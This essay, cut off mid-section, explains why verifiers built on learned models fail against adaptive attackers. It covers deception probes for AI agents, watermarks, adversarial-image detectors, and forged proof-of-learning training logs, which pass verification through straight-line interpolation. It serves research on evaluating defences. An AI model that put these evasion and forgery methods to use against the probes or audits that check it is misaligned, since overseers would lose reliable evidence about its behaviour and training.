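# Why verifiers built from learned models fail against motivated adversaries

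## What a verifier does and how an adversary changes the test

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a claim about an AI model, a text, an image or a training run. Regulators, publishers, schools and AI developers want to use verifiers to check whether a company trained its model the way it reported, whether a machine wrote an essay, whether a particular book was in the training data, or whether a model is lying to its user. Many verifiers are learned, which means their decisions depend on a trained model or its statistics rather than on a rule with a proof. Researchers have attacked and broken many of these learned verifiers. It is harder to establish that they fail in general, and for a single reason, than the list of successful attacks suggests, partly because failed attacks are rarely published.

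In January 2026 the White House posted on X a picture of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The homeland security secretary had already posted an image of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed, and Fortune (2026) reported that the White House version was altered. Reporters at The Intercept tried to find out whether someone had used Google's AI to make the change. Google puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into images that its tools generate or edit, and anyone can ask its chatbot Gemini to check for it. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that Gemini gave conflicting answers within a few hours. It first answered that the file contained markers of Google's AI. The second time, it called the picture an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID. The third time, it cited SynthID and answered that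 Google's AI had not made the image. Google's staff could not reproduce the first result and offered no explanation.

Nobody outside Google could tell what had gone wrong. If the image never carried a watermark, the report of markers was a false alarm, meaning the verifier flagged something it shouldn't have. If the image did carry one, the later report of no Google AI was a miss, meaning the verifier failed to flag something it should have. The "authentic photograph" answer was wrong either way, but that error looks like a fault in the chatbot, which may not have run the watermark check at all. There is no sign that anyone was trying to fool the tool.

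Every verifier is meant to establish a property but measures a proxy for it. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) presented the Gemini check as a way to verify whether Google's AI had generated or edited an image. The check's proxy for that property is a hidden watermark in the pixels. This proxy can be wrong in both directions, since an edited image can lose the watermark and a genuine photograph can acquire it. Most readers of the story presumably cared instead about whether the picture was true to the event, which the watermark doesn't measure.

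A verifier also has an acceptance set, which contains everything it would pass, including things that lack the property it checks for. For a check that screens out AI images, this set contains every possible image from which the decoder recovers too weak a signal. Nobody has made most of those images. A test on ten thousand sample images covers a tiny fraction of the set, and an adversary can search the rest.

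### Weights, gradient steps and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, and the gradient of the loss tells, for every weight, which direction of change would raise the loss and how steeply. A gradient step moves all the weights a little the other way:

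new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples)

The constant η, the learning rate, keeps each step small. Training repeats this step a great many times.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. They change with every input, while the weights are fixed after training. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads activations and predicts a property of what the model is doing. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect deception. They ran records of AI agents doing office and shopping tasks through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and collected the activations at its 27th layer. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate passages where an agent reported something false from passages where it did not.

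### Thresholds and rare cases

The probe's output is a score, and most other verifiers also produce one. Somebody then has to choose a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give a clean example from membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. Training pushes the loss down on the training examples, so an unusually low loss is a hint of membership. The simplest test flags an example x with label y as a member when

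−ℓ(f(x), y) > τ

where f is the model and τ the threshold. Raising τ produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Moving τ never makes the test better at telling members from non-members. Only a better score does that.

The usual summary of a score's quality is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged as the threshold τ varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But it averages over every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. More than half of the area comes from thresholds that flag over 50% of the negatives.

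Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss test on an image classifier trained on half of a standard set of small photographs. On an even mix of members and non-members, the test was right 60% of the time, but at a threshold that allowed 0.1% false alarms, it identified none of the members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, it was right 48% of the time. Conversely, a test that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUROC barely above 0.5.

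The deception probe shows the same gap, though it is a much better classifier. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting false statements by agents. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs; at 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. There were only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is seven runs. The false-alarm rates are per turn, while the catch rates are per run, and the agents in the benchmark averaged 16 turns per run. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce a false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs.

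Low false-alarm rates matter because the thing a detector is meant to find is usually rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of positives and flags 1% of negatives, and that 1 case in 1,000 is positive (the base rate). In 100,000 cases, it catches 95 of the 100 positives and also flags 999 of the 99,900 negatives, so 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. Catching all 100 positives would leave that figure at about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is their limiting factor.

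### What the adversary knows, controls and can afford

All of these rates describe cases that nobody designed to defeat the detector. An adversary changes the input to the test, through either evasion or forgery. Evasion makes something the detector should flag look clean, for instance by removing the watermark from a generated image. Forgery makes a false claim look genuine, for instance by adding the watermark to a real photograph to discredit it.

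The best-studied tool for evasion is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker computes a gradient, as in training, but holds the weights fixed and changes the input in the direction that moves the score. Many small changes can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a weight of plus or minus 0.1 and sums the results. Moving every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by 1. Real networks are not this simple, but images have far more than 1,000 numbers that an attacker can change.

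How much an attacker can do depends on what they know, what they control, what they can query and what resources they have. A threat model specifies these. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attackers' knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the weights.

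An attacker who doesn't know how a detector works can learn enough to evade it by querying it. If the 
detector returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient from it, and if it returns only yes or no, the attacker can still work out where the boundary lies. According to NIST, recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Refusing queries is not a complete defence, because an attacker can train a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and use that input against the real target. Whether to make a detector public is therefore a dilemma. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported in October that Google had opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, and that it reads marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as well as Google's own. The tool is useful to any newsroom in The Intercept's position, but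 it also lets someone who has just tried to remove a mark check whether it worked.

Adversaries' control over the object being checked varies widely. A student controls every word of an essay but not the detector. A company that must prove how it trained a model writes the whole training log itself. A deception probe checks a model's activations, and it isn't obvious whether the adversary is the developer who trains the model, a user who writes the prompt, or the model itself.

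An attacker's budget here means the cost of an attack relative to its gain. NIST describes a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Attacks also become easier once somebody packages the method as a tool. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that internet users have already built tools that purportedly remove SynthID marks.

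An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for AI systems that look things up in document collections, repeats the standard view that testing a defence only against attacks that predate it establishes nothing. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how the attacker's advantage grows in deployment, because the attacker revises after each failure while the defence typically stays the same and retains nothing from the attempts. That paper concerns filters against chatbot misuse, but published watermarks and released text detectors have the same problem. It is worse for watermarks, because nobody can re-mark the images already in circulation.

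### The digital signature as a yardstick

It is fair to hold learned verifiers to a high standard because one kind of verifier, the digital signature scheme, comes close to meeting it. The scheme gives the signer a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone can then run a fixed procedure on the message, the signature and the public key, and get yes or no. A yes is evidence that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. It is not evidence that the message is true or that the key hasn't been stolen, which leaves a narrow, known gap between what the check establishes and what people want to know.

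The usual security definition for digital signatures assumes that the adversary knows the whole algorithm, can test as many candidate forgeries as he likes, can obtain signatures on messages he chooses, and moves last. He must still be unable to produce a valid signature on any new message. Forgeries that the verifier would accept do exist, since a valid signature is a string of digits that satisfies an equation. The scheme is secure because finding one without the key takes an infeasible amount of computation.

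The claim that forging a signature is infeasible rests on a hardness assumption, a widely tested belief about what computers cannot do in practice. For many schemes, cryptographers have proved that anyone who can forge a signature can also solve a particular mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. NIST's taxonomy contrasts machine learning with cryptography that is secure "in an information-theoretic sense". That description doesn't fit signatures, because an adversary with unlimited computing time could try every private key. But NIST is right that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so people adopt defences because they appear to work.

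Hardness beliefs do sometimes fail, and there were several challenges to them in 2026. In July, SC Media (2026), in *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme. The attack recovers the private key in under four hours on a single server, but only at a small challenge size that no production system uses. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Days earlier, however, Anthropic had published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of those standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’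 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported a review panel's estimate that this attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have done roughly 2¹¹⁸.

So the standard is also a belief, but mathematicians can state it in one sentence and try to disprove it directly. It is hard to state the corresponding belief for an AI-text detector in one sentence.

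### How far each verifier is learned

The main cases do not all depend on learning in the same way.

| Verifier | Property | Proxy | What is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The company trained this model by the steps in its log | Distance between the logged weights and weights from a re-run | No classifier; the tolerance comes from measured noise in training |
| Text watermark | A particular model wrote the text | Surplus of word choices that a secret key favours | In many schemes nothing; the test is keyed statistics |
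| Image watermark | A particular company's AI made or edited the image | Signal that a decoder recovers from the pixels | The decoder, a trained network |
| AI-text detector | A machine wrote the text | Resemblance to known machine text, or predictability to a language model | A classifier, or the model that supplies the statistics |
| Membership inference audit | The document was in the training data | Loss on the document, compared with what one would expect | The audited model, often with further models for comparison |
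| Deception probe | The model is deceiving someone | A classifier's score on activations | The classifier and the model it reads |

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a scheme in which the company saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats k training steps with the logged data, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the checkpoint W that the company logged at that point. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) states that the verifier accepts if the distance d(W, W′) is less than a tolerance δ. The tolerance has to exceed the small differences that arise when different hardware repeats the same arithmetic, and it should stay far below the distance between two separate training runs.

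That rule uses no trained classifier, but its acceptance set is still large. The set contains every point within δ of W′, which is a disc for a model with two weights and a ball in billions of dimensions for a model with billions. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces all those weights to a single number, so several different checkpoints can pass.

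To watermark text, the generator shifts the odds of particular words as it writes. The detector then compares the word choices with the pattern of scores expected for marked and unmarked text, as Digital Trends explains for Google's version. If a secret key determines the pattern and ordinary writing has no relation to the key, the designer can calculate the false-alarm rate, much as one calculates the odds of a run of heads. With a trained classifier, the tester has to measure that rate on whatever human writing they collected. The watermark calculation doesn't limit how often the detector will miss marked text that somebody has rewritten.

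These differences matter when looking for a single explanation of the failures. Adversarial examples are the obvious candidate because trained networks are so vulnerable to them, and they could explain failures in image decoders, classifiers and probes. But they cannot be the whole cause if forged training logs pass a plain distance check, or if rewording defeats a test that contains no network.

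## Detectors of adversarial images

Adversarial examples came to wide attention in 2014, and for the next few years researchers tried to build classifiers that would label the altered images correctly. Most of those attempts failed. By 2016 several groups had turned to detecting altered images and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. Such a detector is a verifier placed in front of another model, meant to establish that nobody has manipulated the image to mislead the classifier. As a proxy, it checks for some difference that its designers believed separates manipulated images from ordinary ones.

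Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a classifier an extra output class for outliers and trained it to put adversarial images there. They also tried a statistical test that compares batches of images. They noted that such a test can reveal that an attack is under way but can't identify the manipulated image.

### Ten detectors re-tested

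Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors. They took these from the first seven papers to propose any, rather than picking weak targets. Three of the ten were neural networks trained to tell altered images from natural ones. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Most of these relied on the theory that adversarial changes lie in directions in which natural images vary little. Two compared the statistics of images, or of the network's activations, with those of natural data. The remaining two checked whether the label stayed the same when the image or the network was changed. One blurred the image, and the other ran the network many times with random units switched off (dropout).

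The designers had mostly tested their detectors against quick attacks that ignored the detector. They often used the fast gradient sign attack, which was meant to demonstrate how linearly networks behave, not to produce high-quality attacks. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger, iterative attack and considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knows its design but not its parameters (grey-box), and one who knows both (white-box). Even against the attacker unaware of the detector, six of the ten detectors did much worse than believed.

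For the fully informed attacker, they usually folded the detector into the classifier, so that an alarm became one more class the combined system could output. The attack then searched for a small change to the image that would produce a wrong class other than the alarm. When both parts are neural networks, the attacker can compute gradients through both, so fooling two models is much the same kind of search as fooling one. The table gives three results, from MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Distortion is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels.

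| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it | Mean distortion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra outlier class (digits) | Caught 98.5% | Every attack succeeded | 2.26, against 2.05 with no detector |
| Network reading inner layers (photographs) | Caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | Attack defeated it completely | 0.227, against 0.169 |
| Dropout (photographs) | Caught 95% | 98% of attacks succeeded | 1.1, about five times as much |

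The network that takes inner layers as input had caught 99% of the simple attacks. Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. When the attacker trained a substitute for the outlier-class detector on separate data and attacked the substitute, 98% of the resulting images fooled the real detector.

The dropout detector still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They realised that gradient descent handled their objective poorly, so they replaced it with one that aimed to make many fixed copies of the randomised network give the same wrong label. The attack's success rate then rose to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. They called dropout the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken", although people still could not see the changes to the photographs.

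Some detectors relied on differences that turned out to be artifacts of a particular dataset. On the digits, one of the principal-component detectors worked because the border pixels of natural images are almost always exactly zero, while the usual attacks leave them slightly positive. An attacker can leave the border alone, and on the photographs the difference disappeared. Another detector flagged images whose activations looked unlikely for their class, but on the photographs the adversarial version looked *more* likely than the original 80% of the time. Carlini and Wagner concluded that there was no known property that separates adversarial images from natural ones in general. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, still describes adversarial inputs as inherently following a different distribution. The outputs of known attacks often do, but an attacker who knows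 the test can look for adversarial images that don't.

Combining detectors did not help much either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked combinations of detectors and found that they were not significantly more resilient than the individual detectors.

### Adaptive evaluation becomes the norm

Carlini and Wagner asked researchers proposing new defences to attack their own work with full knowledge of it, to report how much a detector catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, to test on more than digits, and to release their code. The first request became a standard. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) added that an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is completely specified, and that only the threat model should limit the attack. If the defence then changes, the new version needs a new adaptive attack.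 The paper compared the final attack to a test set, which researchers should not use to tune a model.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check whether the better-tested defences were robust, they picked thirteen from leading conferences, including both detectors and classifiers. They chose defences that used a variety of ideas and reported on every one. All thirteen lost substantial accuracy to improved attacks, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. Because the defences were selected before they were attacked, this is better evidence of a general weakness than a collection of published breaks would be.

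The attacks needed no new techniques. The designers had tried adaptive attacks, but poor ones, and the same mistakes recurred.

Many designers of adversarial-image detectors tested them with an attack that had broken some earlier defence. One detector added random noise to an image and raised an alarm if the classifier's scores shifted too much. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues saw that one standard attack produces images on which the classifier is abnormally confident, while another produces images abnormally close to the boundary between classes. The detector was picking up these two quirks, so they searched instead for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

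In other cases, the attack used to test the defence optimised the wrong quantity. One defence used a separate detector for each class. Its designers seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right, but their attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once. An attacker only has to satisfy the detector for the class that the classifier outputs, so most of that effort was wasted. Attacks on one class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence, and from 55% to 37% in another. The second version still gave some protection, but less than plain adversarial training, in which the developer trains a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

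In other cases, the search for adversarial images failed because designers ran too few steps or did not account for randomness in their own defence. One network's outputs varied so sharply that an attacker could not use the gradient at one point to predict outputs in the surrounding region. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for the strongest version. Averaging the gradient over many random nearby points reduced that to 0.16%.

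Tramèr and colleagues warned against using their own attacks as a checklist, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They also held that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", a claim that now looks less safe. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences on their own. Its agent succeeded on 13% of the real ones, and a stronger model on 21%. Those were models of early 2025, so the figures are probably a poor guide to current ones. Researchers have since applied adaptive re-testing to defences for language models, including misuse classifiers. Detection has become urgent again because text planted in a document can redirect an AI agent, as Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) point out in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*.

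### A detector is a classifier in disguise

The failures of these particular detectors don't rule out a better one, but Tramèr (2021) gave a reason to doubt that one will be found. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, he proved that anyone who has a detector robust to changes of size e can use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size e/2.

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance e, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Rejecting the unaltered x counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

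A detector is robust within distance e of an image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within that distance. Tramèr's classifier uses such a detector to label images that an attacker has moved at most e/2 from x. It first runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within e/2 of the altered image for one that the detector doesn't reject, and outputs the detector's label for that one.

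The search always finds a label, because the original x is within e/2 of the new point and is green. It never finds a wrong label, because every point in the small disc is within e/2 + e/2 = e of x and so lies inside the large disc, where there are no wrong labels. The search therefore turns a detector that can reject images into a classifier that labels them correctly. Over a set of images, if the detector fails on a share β under attacks of size e, the classifier fails on at most a share β under attacks of size e/2, and it does no worse than the detector on unaltered images. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

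Conversely, a classifier robust at e/2 yields a detector robust at e. The detector rejects an image whenever some point within e/2 of it gets a different label. This direction has a greater drawback, because the detector also rejects natural images on which the classifier is fragile.

The construction can't be used as a practical classifier because it has to search for a point that the detector accepts, which is in general intractable when the image has thousands of pixel values and the detector is a neural network. The theorem also doesn't show that robust detectors are impossible, and most researchers assume that robust classification is possible because people manage it. Finally, the argument needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of size for adversarial patches, which are sticker-like blocks of altered pixels, does not obey it.

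The theorem is still useful for judging claims about detectors. Anyone who claims a detector robust at distortion e is also claiming that a slow classifier robust at e/2 exists, and researchers have a much better idea of what classifiers can achieve. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. One paper in effect claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distortion of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. One paper claimed robustness on digits to changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker could replace one digit with the other.

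This is weaker grounds for suspicion if unlimited computing time at the moment of classification would make robust classifiers easy to build. Tramèr thought it probably would not, because the limit seemed to be data. Adversarially trained networks already reach 100% accuracy under attack on their own training images but fall short on new ones. Gluch and colleagues have since given some reason to doubt that view. They proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for certain specially constructed tasks a defence that computes more after seeing the input can beat every defence that publishes a fixed model. But their tasks involve generating answers, not classifying images, so the sanity check for image detectors seems about as trustworthy as before.

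Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of their accuracy, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier at 4/255 (every colour value may change by up to 4 steps on a 0 to 255 scale) had 39% accuracy, and a certified detector at 8/255 had 37%.

Passing the check shows very little, though. One of the two detectors that passed was the noise-based one, which caught nothing when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it. The claims made for it were wrong even though they were modest enough to be plausible.

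### Robust classification in 2025 and 2026

The comparison has changed little since. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, where a classifier is scored as correct on an image only if a standard set of attacks fails to change its answer. In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97%, up from 71.07%. They used a different type of network, about as large as the previous best, and trained it for much longer on mostly synthetic images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gave the best scores on the main public leaderboard as 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 62.12% for the larger ImageNet collection, where the perturbations are half as large. The newest model on that leaderboard dated from 2024. Methods that train with less compute score much lower. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift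 the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports about 50% for a small network in November 2026, less than half a point above the best earlier fast method.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of them correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, and Bunzel found a gap of 12 points on ImageNet. All of the figures for accuracy under attack are upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them.

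Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judged in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks were still "nowhere near as robust as human vision" after a decade of work. They took the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class, which is in effect its acceptance set for that class, and measured how many dimensions it spreads over. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural photographs of one class spread over about 10. The most robust networks had smaller sets, but these were still far larger than the set of images a person would accept.

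## Proof-of-learning and its forged training logs

The image detectors all involved a trained network, and attackers computed gradients through it. The proof-of-learning test repeats some training steps and measures a distance, without using a trained classifier. Researchers still forged logs that passed, and the forgery that needed the least computation used no gradients.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* mainly to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief who copies a model's final weights can claim to have trained it, but only the real trainer has a record of the training that produced them. They also intended the scheme for outsourced training, where a company pays others to do the computation and wants to know that they did it properly.

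### What the trainer logs and the verifier repeats

The log contains a checkpoint for every k steps, a list of the examples used in each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, so the trainer can't swap in other data later. The trainer then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that a thief can't copy the log and claim to have published it first.

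The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look like random numbers from the distribution that the trainer named. Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. In experiments on two networks, the test rejected the smaller network's weights after only seven steps of training on average, and the larger network's after a single step. A trainer who started from an existing model must supply a log for that model too.

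Next, the verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the k steps in each, and checks that the result lies within the tolerance δ of the logged weights.

The tolerance allows for small differences in how processors and their software round and add numbers. Jia and colleagues measured the effect with two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They expressed each error as a fraction of the average distance between two models trained separately on the same data. On CIFAR-10, repeating one step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the entire run of 78,000 steps, from the same start and with the same data in the same order, gave 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would. Switching the software to its deterministic mode reduced this only to 0.569 and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage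 point. Because the error grows so large over a full run, the verifier has to check short stretches of training.

Repeating every interval would take as much computation as training. So within each epoch (one pass through the training data), the verifier checks only the Q intervals over which the weights moved furthest. Honest steps tend to be small, and Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to show up as large jumps. In one forgery they tested, the thief trains a fresh model briefly, trains the stolen model for one more epoch, and joins the two logs. Every step in the result is genuine except the jump where the logs meet, which is about one reference distance long. Checking the largest step in each epoch finds this jump every time, whereas checking 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

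### A security claim about cost

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a log that passes verification takes at least as much work as training the model. They assume the attacker has the final weights, architecture and training data, and can alter the data, but doesn't know the random choices in the original run, such as the order of the examples.

They offered this as a conjecture, without proof, and its wording covers only attackers who invert the training steps numerically. They argued that an attacker who works backwards from the stolen weights must compute at least one gradient for each step he undoes, just as a trainer does for each step. In their experiments, taking larger backward steps to save work produced errors that soon grew too large, and the weights reached at the end did not look like a random initialization. They also conceded that an attacker who knew Q could evade the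 check by putting Q genuine but very large steps into each epoch. As remedies they suggested a larger Q, some random checks, or periodic tests of the model's accuracy.

Even if forging a training log were as expensive as claimed, that would be of limited use to a regulator. The expense would deter a thief, who wants to avoid paying for training, but a developer that forges a log to deny having trained on certain data may be willing to pay for a second run.

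### Training data that lead nowhere

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, adapted the method of altering images to make a classifier mislabel them. They imperceptibly altered training images so that a step of training on them would connect two checkpoints that the forger had made up. They assumed that the verifier had not seen the dataset beforehand and so had no originals to compare the images with.

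In their first attack, the adversary trains honestly for a while and then tries to cover the remaining distance to the stolen weights with one altered batch of images. In their own test on CIFAR-10, this left an error of 0.28, against 0.03 for an honest log, and took about as much computing time as honest training.

The second attack requires solving an easier problem. The forger draws random starting weights and rearranges them to match the size order of the stolen model's weights, so the largest is in the same position in both, and so on. The statistical test checks only the distribution of the values, so this start passes, and it is closer to the stolen weights than an ordinary random start. The forger then spaces checkpoints between start and end so that neighbours are less than δ apart, and alters the images until they produce almost no gradient, for which ten rounds of adjustment per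 batch were enough. When the verifier repeats the steps, the weights hardly move, so they stay within δ of the next checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations per step of the forged log for this attack, against 78,000 for the whole honest run, so it saves work as long as the forged log has fewer than about 2,500 steps. A third attack was faster because it adjusted all the batches in an interval together. In timed tests on CIFAR-10, its forged logs passed verification and took less time to produce than honest training when they had between 1,000 and 6,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues could also make the accuracy of the forged checkpoints rise much as it does in honest training, which defeats one of the remedies Jia and colleagues had suggested.

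Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included some of the protocol's designers, objected to the attack in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They pointed out that the errors for honest logs in the attack paper were about ten times smaller than in the original experiments, which suggested that Zhang and colleagues had created and verified the logs on the same machine. The attack also relied on a checkpoint interval, k, of 100 steps, although the verifier should set k. With k at 10, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. Fang and colleagues concluded that the weaknesses were easy to address if trainers published hashes of their data, rather than the data, and timestamped their logs.

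### Checkpoints on a straight line

A few months later, Fang, Jia and several others from the original group overturned that conclusion in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They repeated their objections to the earlier attacks, then presented two new attacks that required less computation.

They had failed to make Zhang and colleagues' first attack converge, and offered an intuition for why. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 continuous ones, so altering an image can produce only a tiny share of the possible updates. The intuition is a bit shaky, because the attack alters a batch, and a batch of 128 images has about 393,000 numbers. But neither group got the attack to work. The second attack worked in the published setting on CIFAR-100, with k at 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, but stopped converging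 when Fang and colleagues cut both k and the tolerance by a factor of ten.

Their own first attack, the infinitesimal update attack, also uses steps smaller than the tolerance, but without altered images. The forger draws a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights and spaces checkpoints evenly along it. The forger then logs a learning rate so close to zero that when the verifier repeats the training steps, the weights barely move, whatever the data. The verifier therefore ends up close to where it started, and its distance from the next logged checkpoint is within the tolerance.

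The forged log stays well within the verifier's tolerance. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes 391 steps per epoch, or 78,200 steps over 200 epochs. A checkpoint every 100 steps divides the log into 782 intervals. If the start and end lie one reference distance apart, each interval covers 1/782 of that distance, or about 0.0013. The tolerance in the experiments was 0.008, so roughly 130 intervals would have been enough.

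A tighter tolerance would not have helped much. Honest repeats of a single step differ by about 0.001, so the tolerance can't be set far below that without rejecting honest trainers. If the trainer had to log all 78,200 steps, the gaps between checkpoints on the forged straight line would shrink to about 0.000013, nearly 80 times smaller than that noise. Honest training normally moves the weights by much more than δ between checkpoints, because it takes a long, winding route instead of the straight line in the forged log.

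Fang and colleagues tested the attack with the original set-up, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and let the verifier check every interval. The forged logs passed in both cases. Forging them took about one forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output) per interval. They calculated that Zhang and colleagues' second attack needed at least 43,100 forward passes per interval, with ten rounds of adjustment and k at 100. The forger can use any random data in place of the training data, so publishing hashes of the training data doesn't protect against the attack.

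This fits poorly with the idea that learned verifiers fail because neural networks are easy to fool. The attack that always worked required no optimisation, just a set of points that would pass the distance test even though no training run had produced them. The attack based on adversarial examples took more computation and was unreliable.

The second new attack exploits how the verifier chooses intervals. In each epoch, the forger takes a few genuine training steps with a large learning rate and fills in the rest by interpolation. The genuine steps are the largest, so the verifier picks them, repeats them and finds nothing wrong. Fang and colleagues set Q to 5 and gave the forged log five genuine updates per epoch, and the verifier checked those five every time. Jia and colleagues had already conceded this weakness when they proposed the protocol. The attack works only if the verifier checks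 no more intervals than the forger expects, so it is easier to prevent than the straight-line attack, but the verifier has to repeat more of the training run.

### What a proof would have to assume

Fang and colleagues asked what would have to be true for the protocol to be secure, and arrived at three assumptions.

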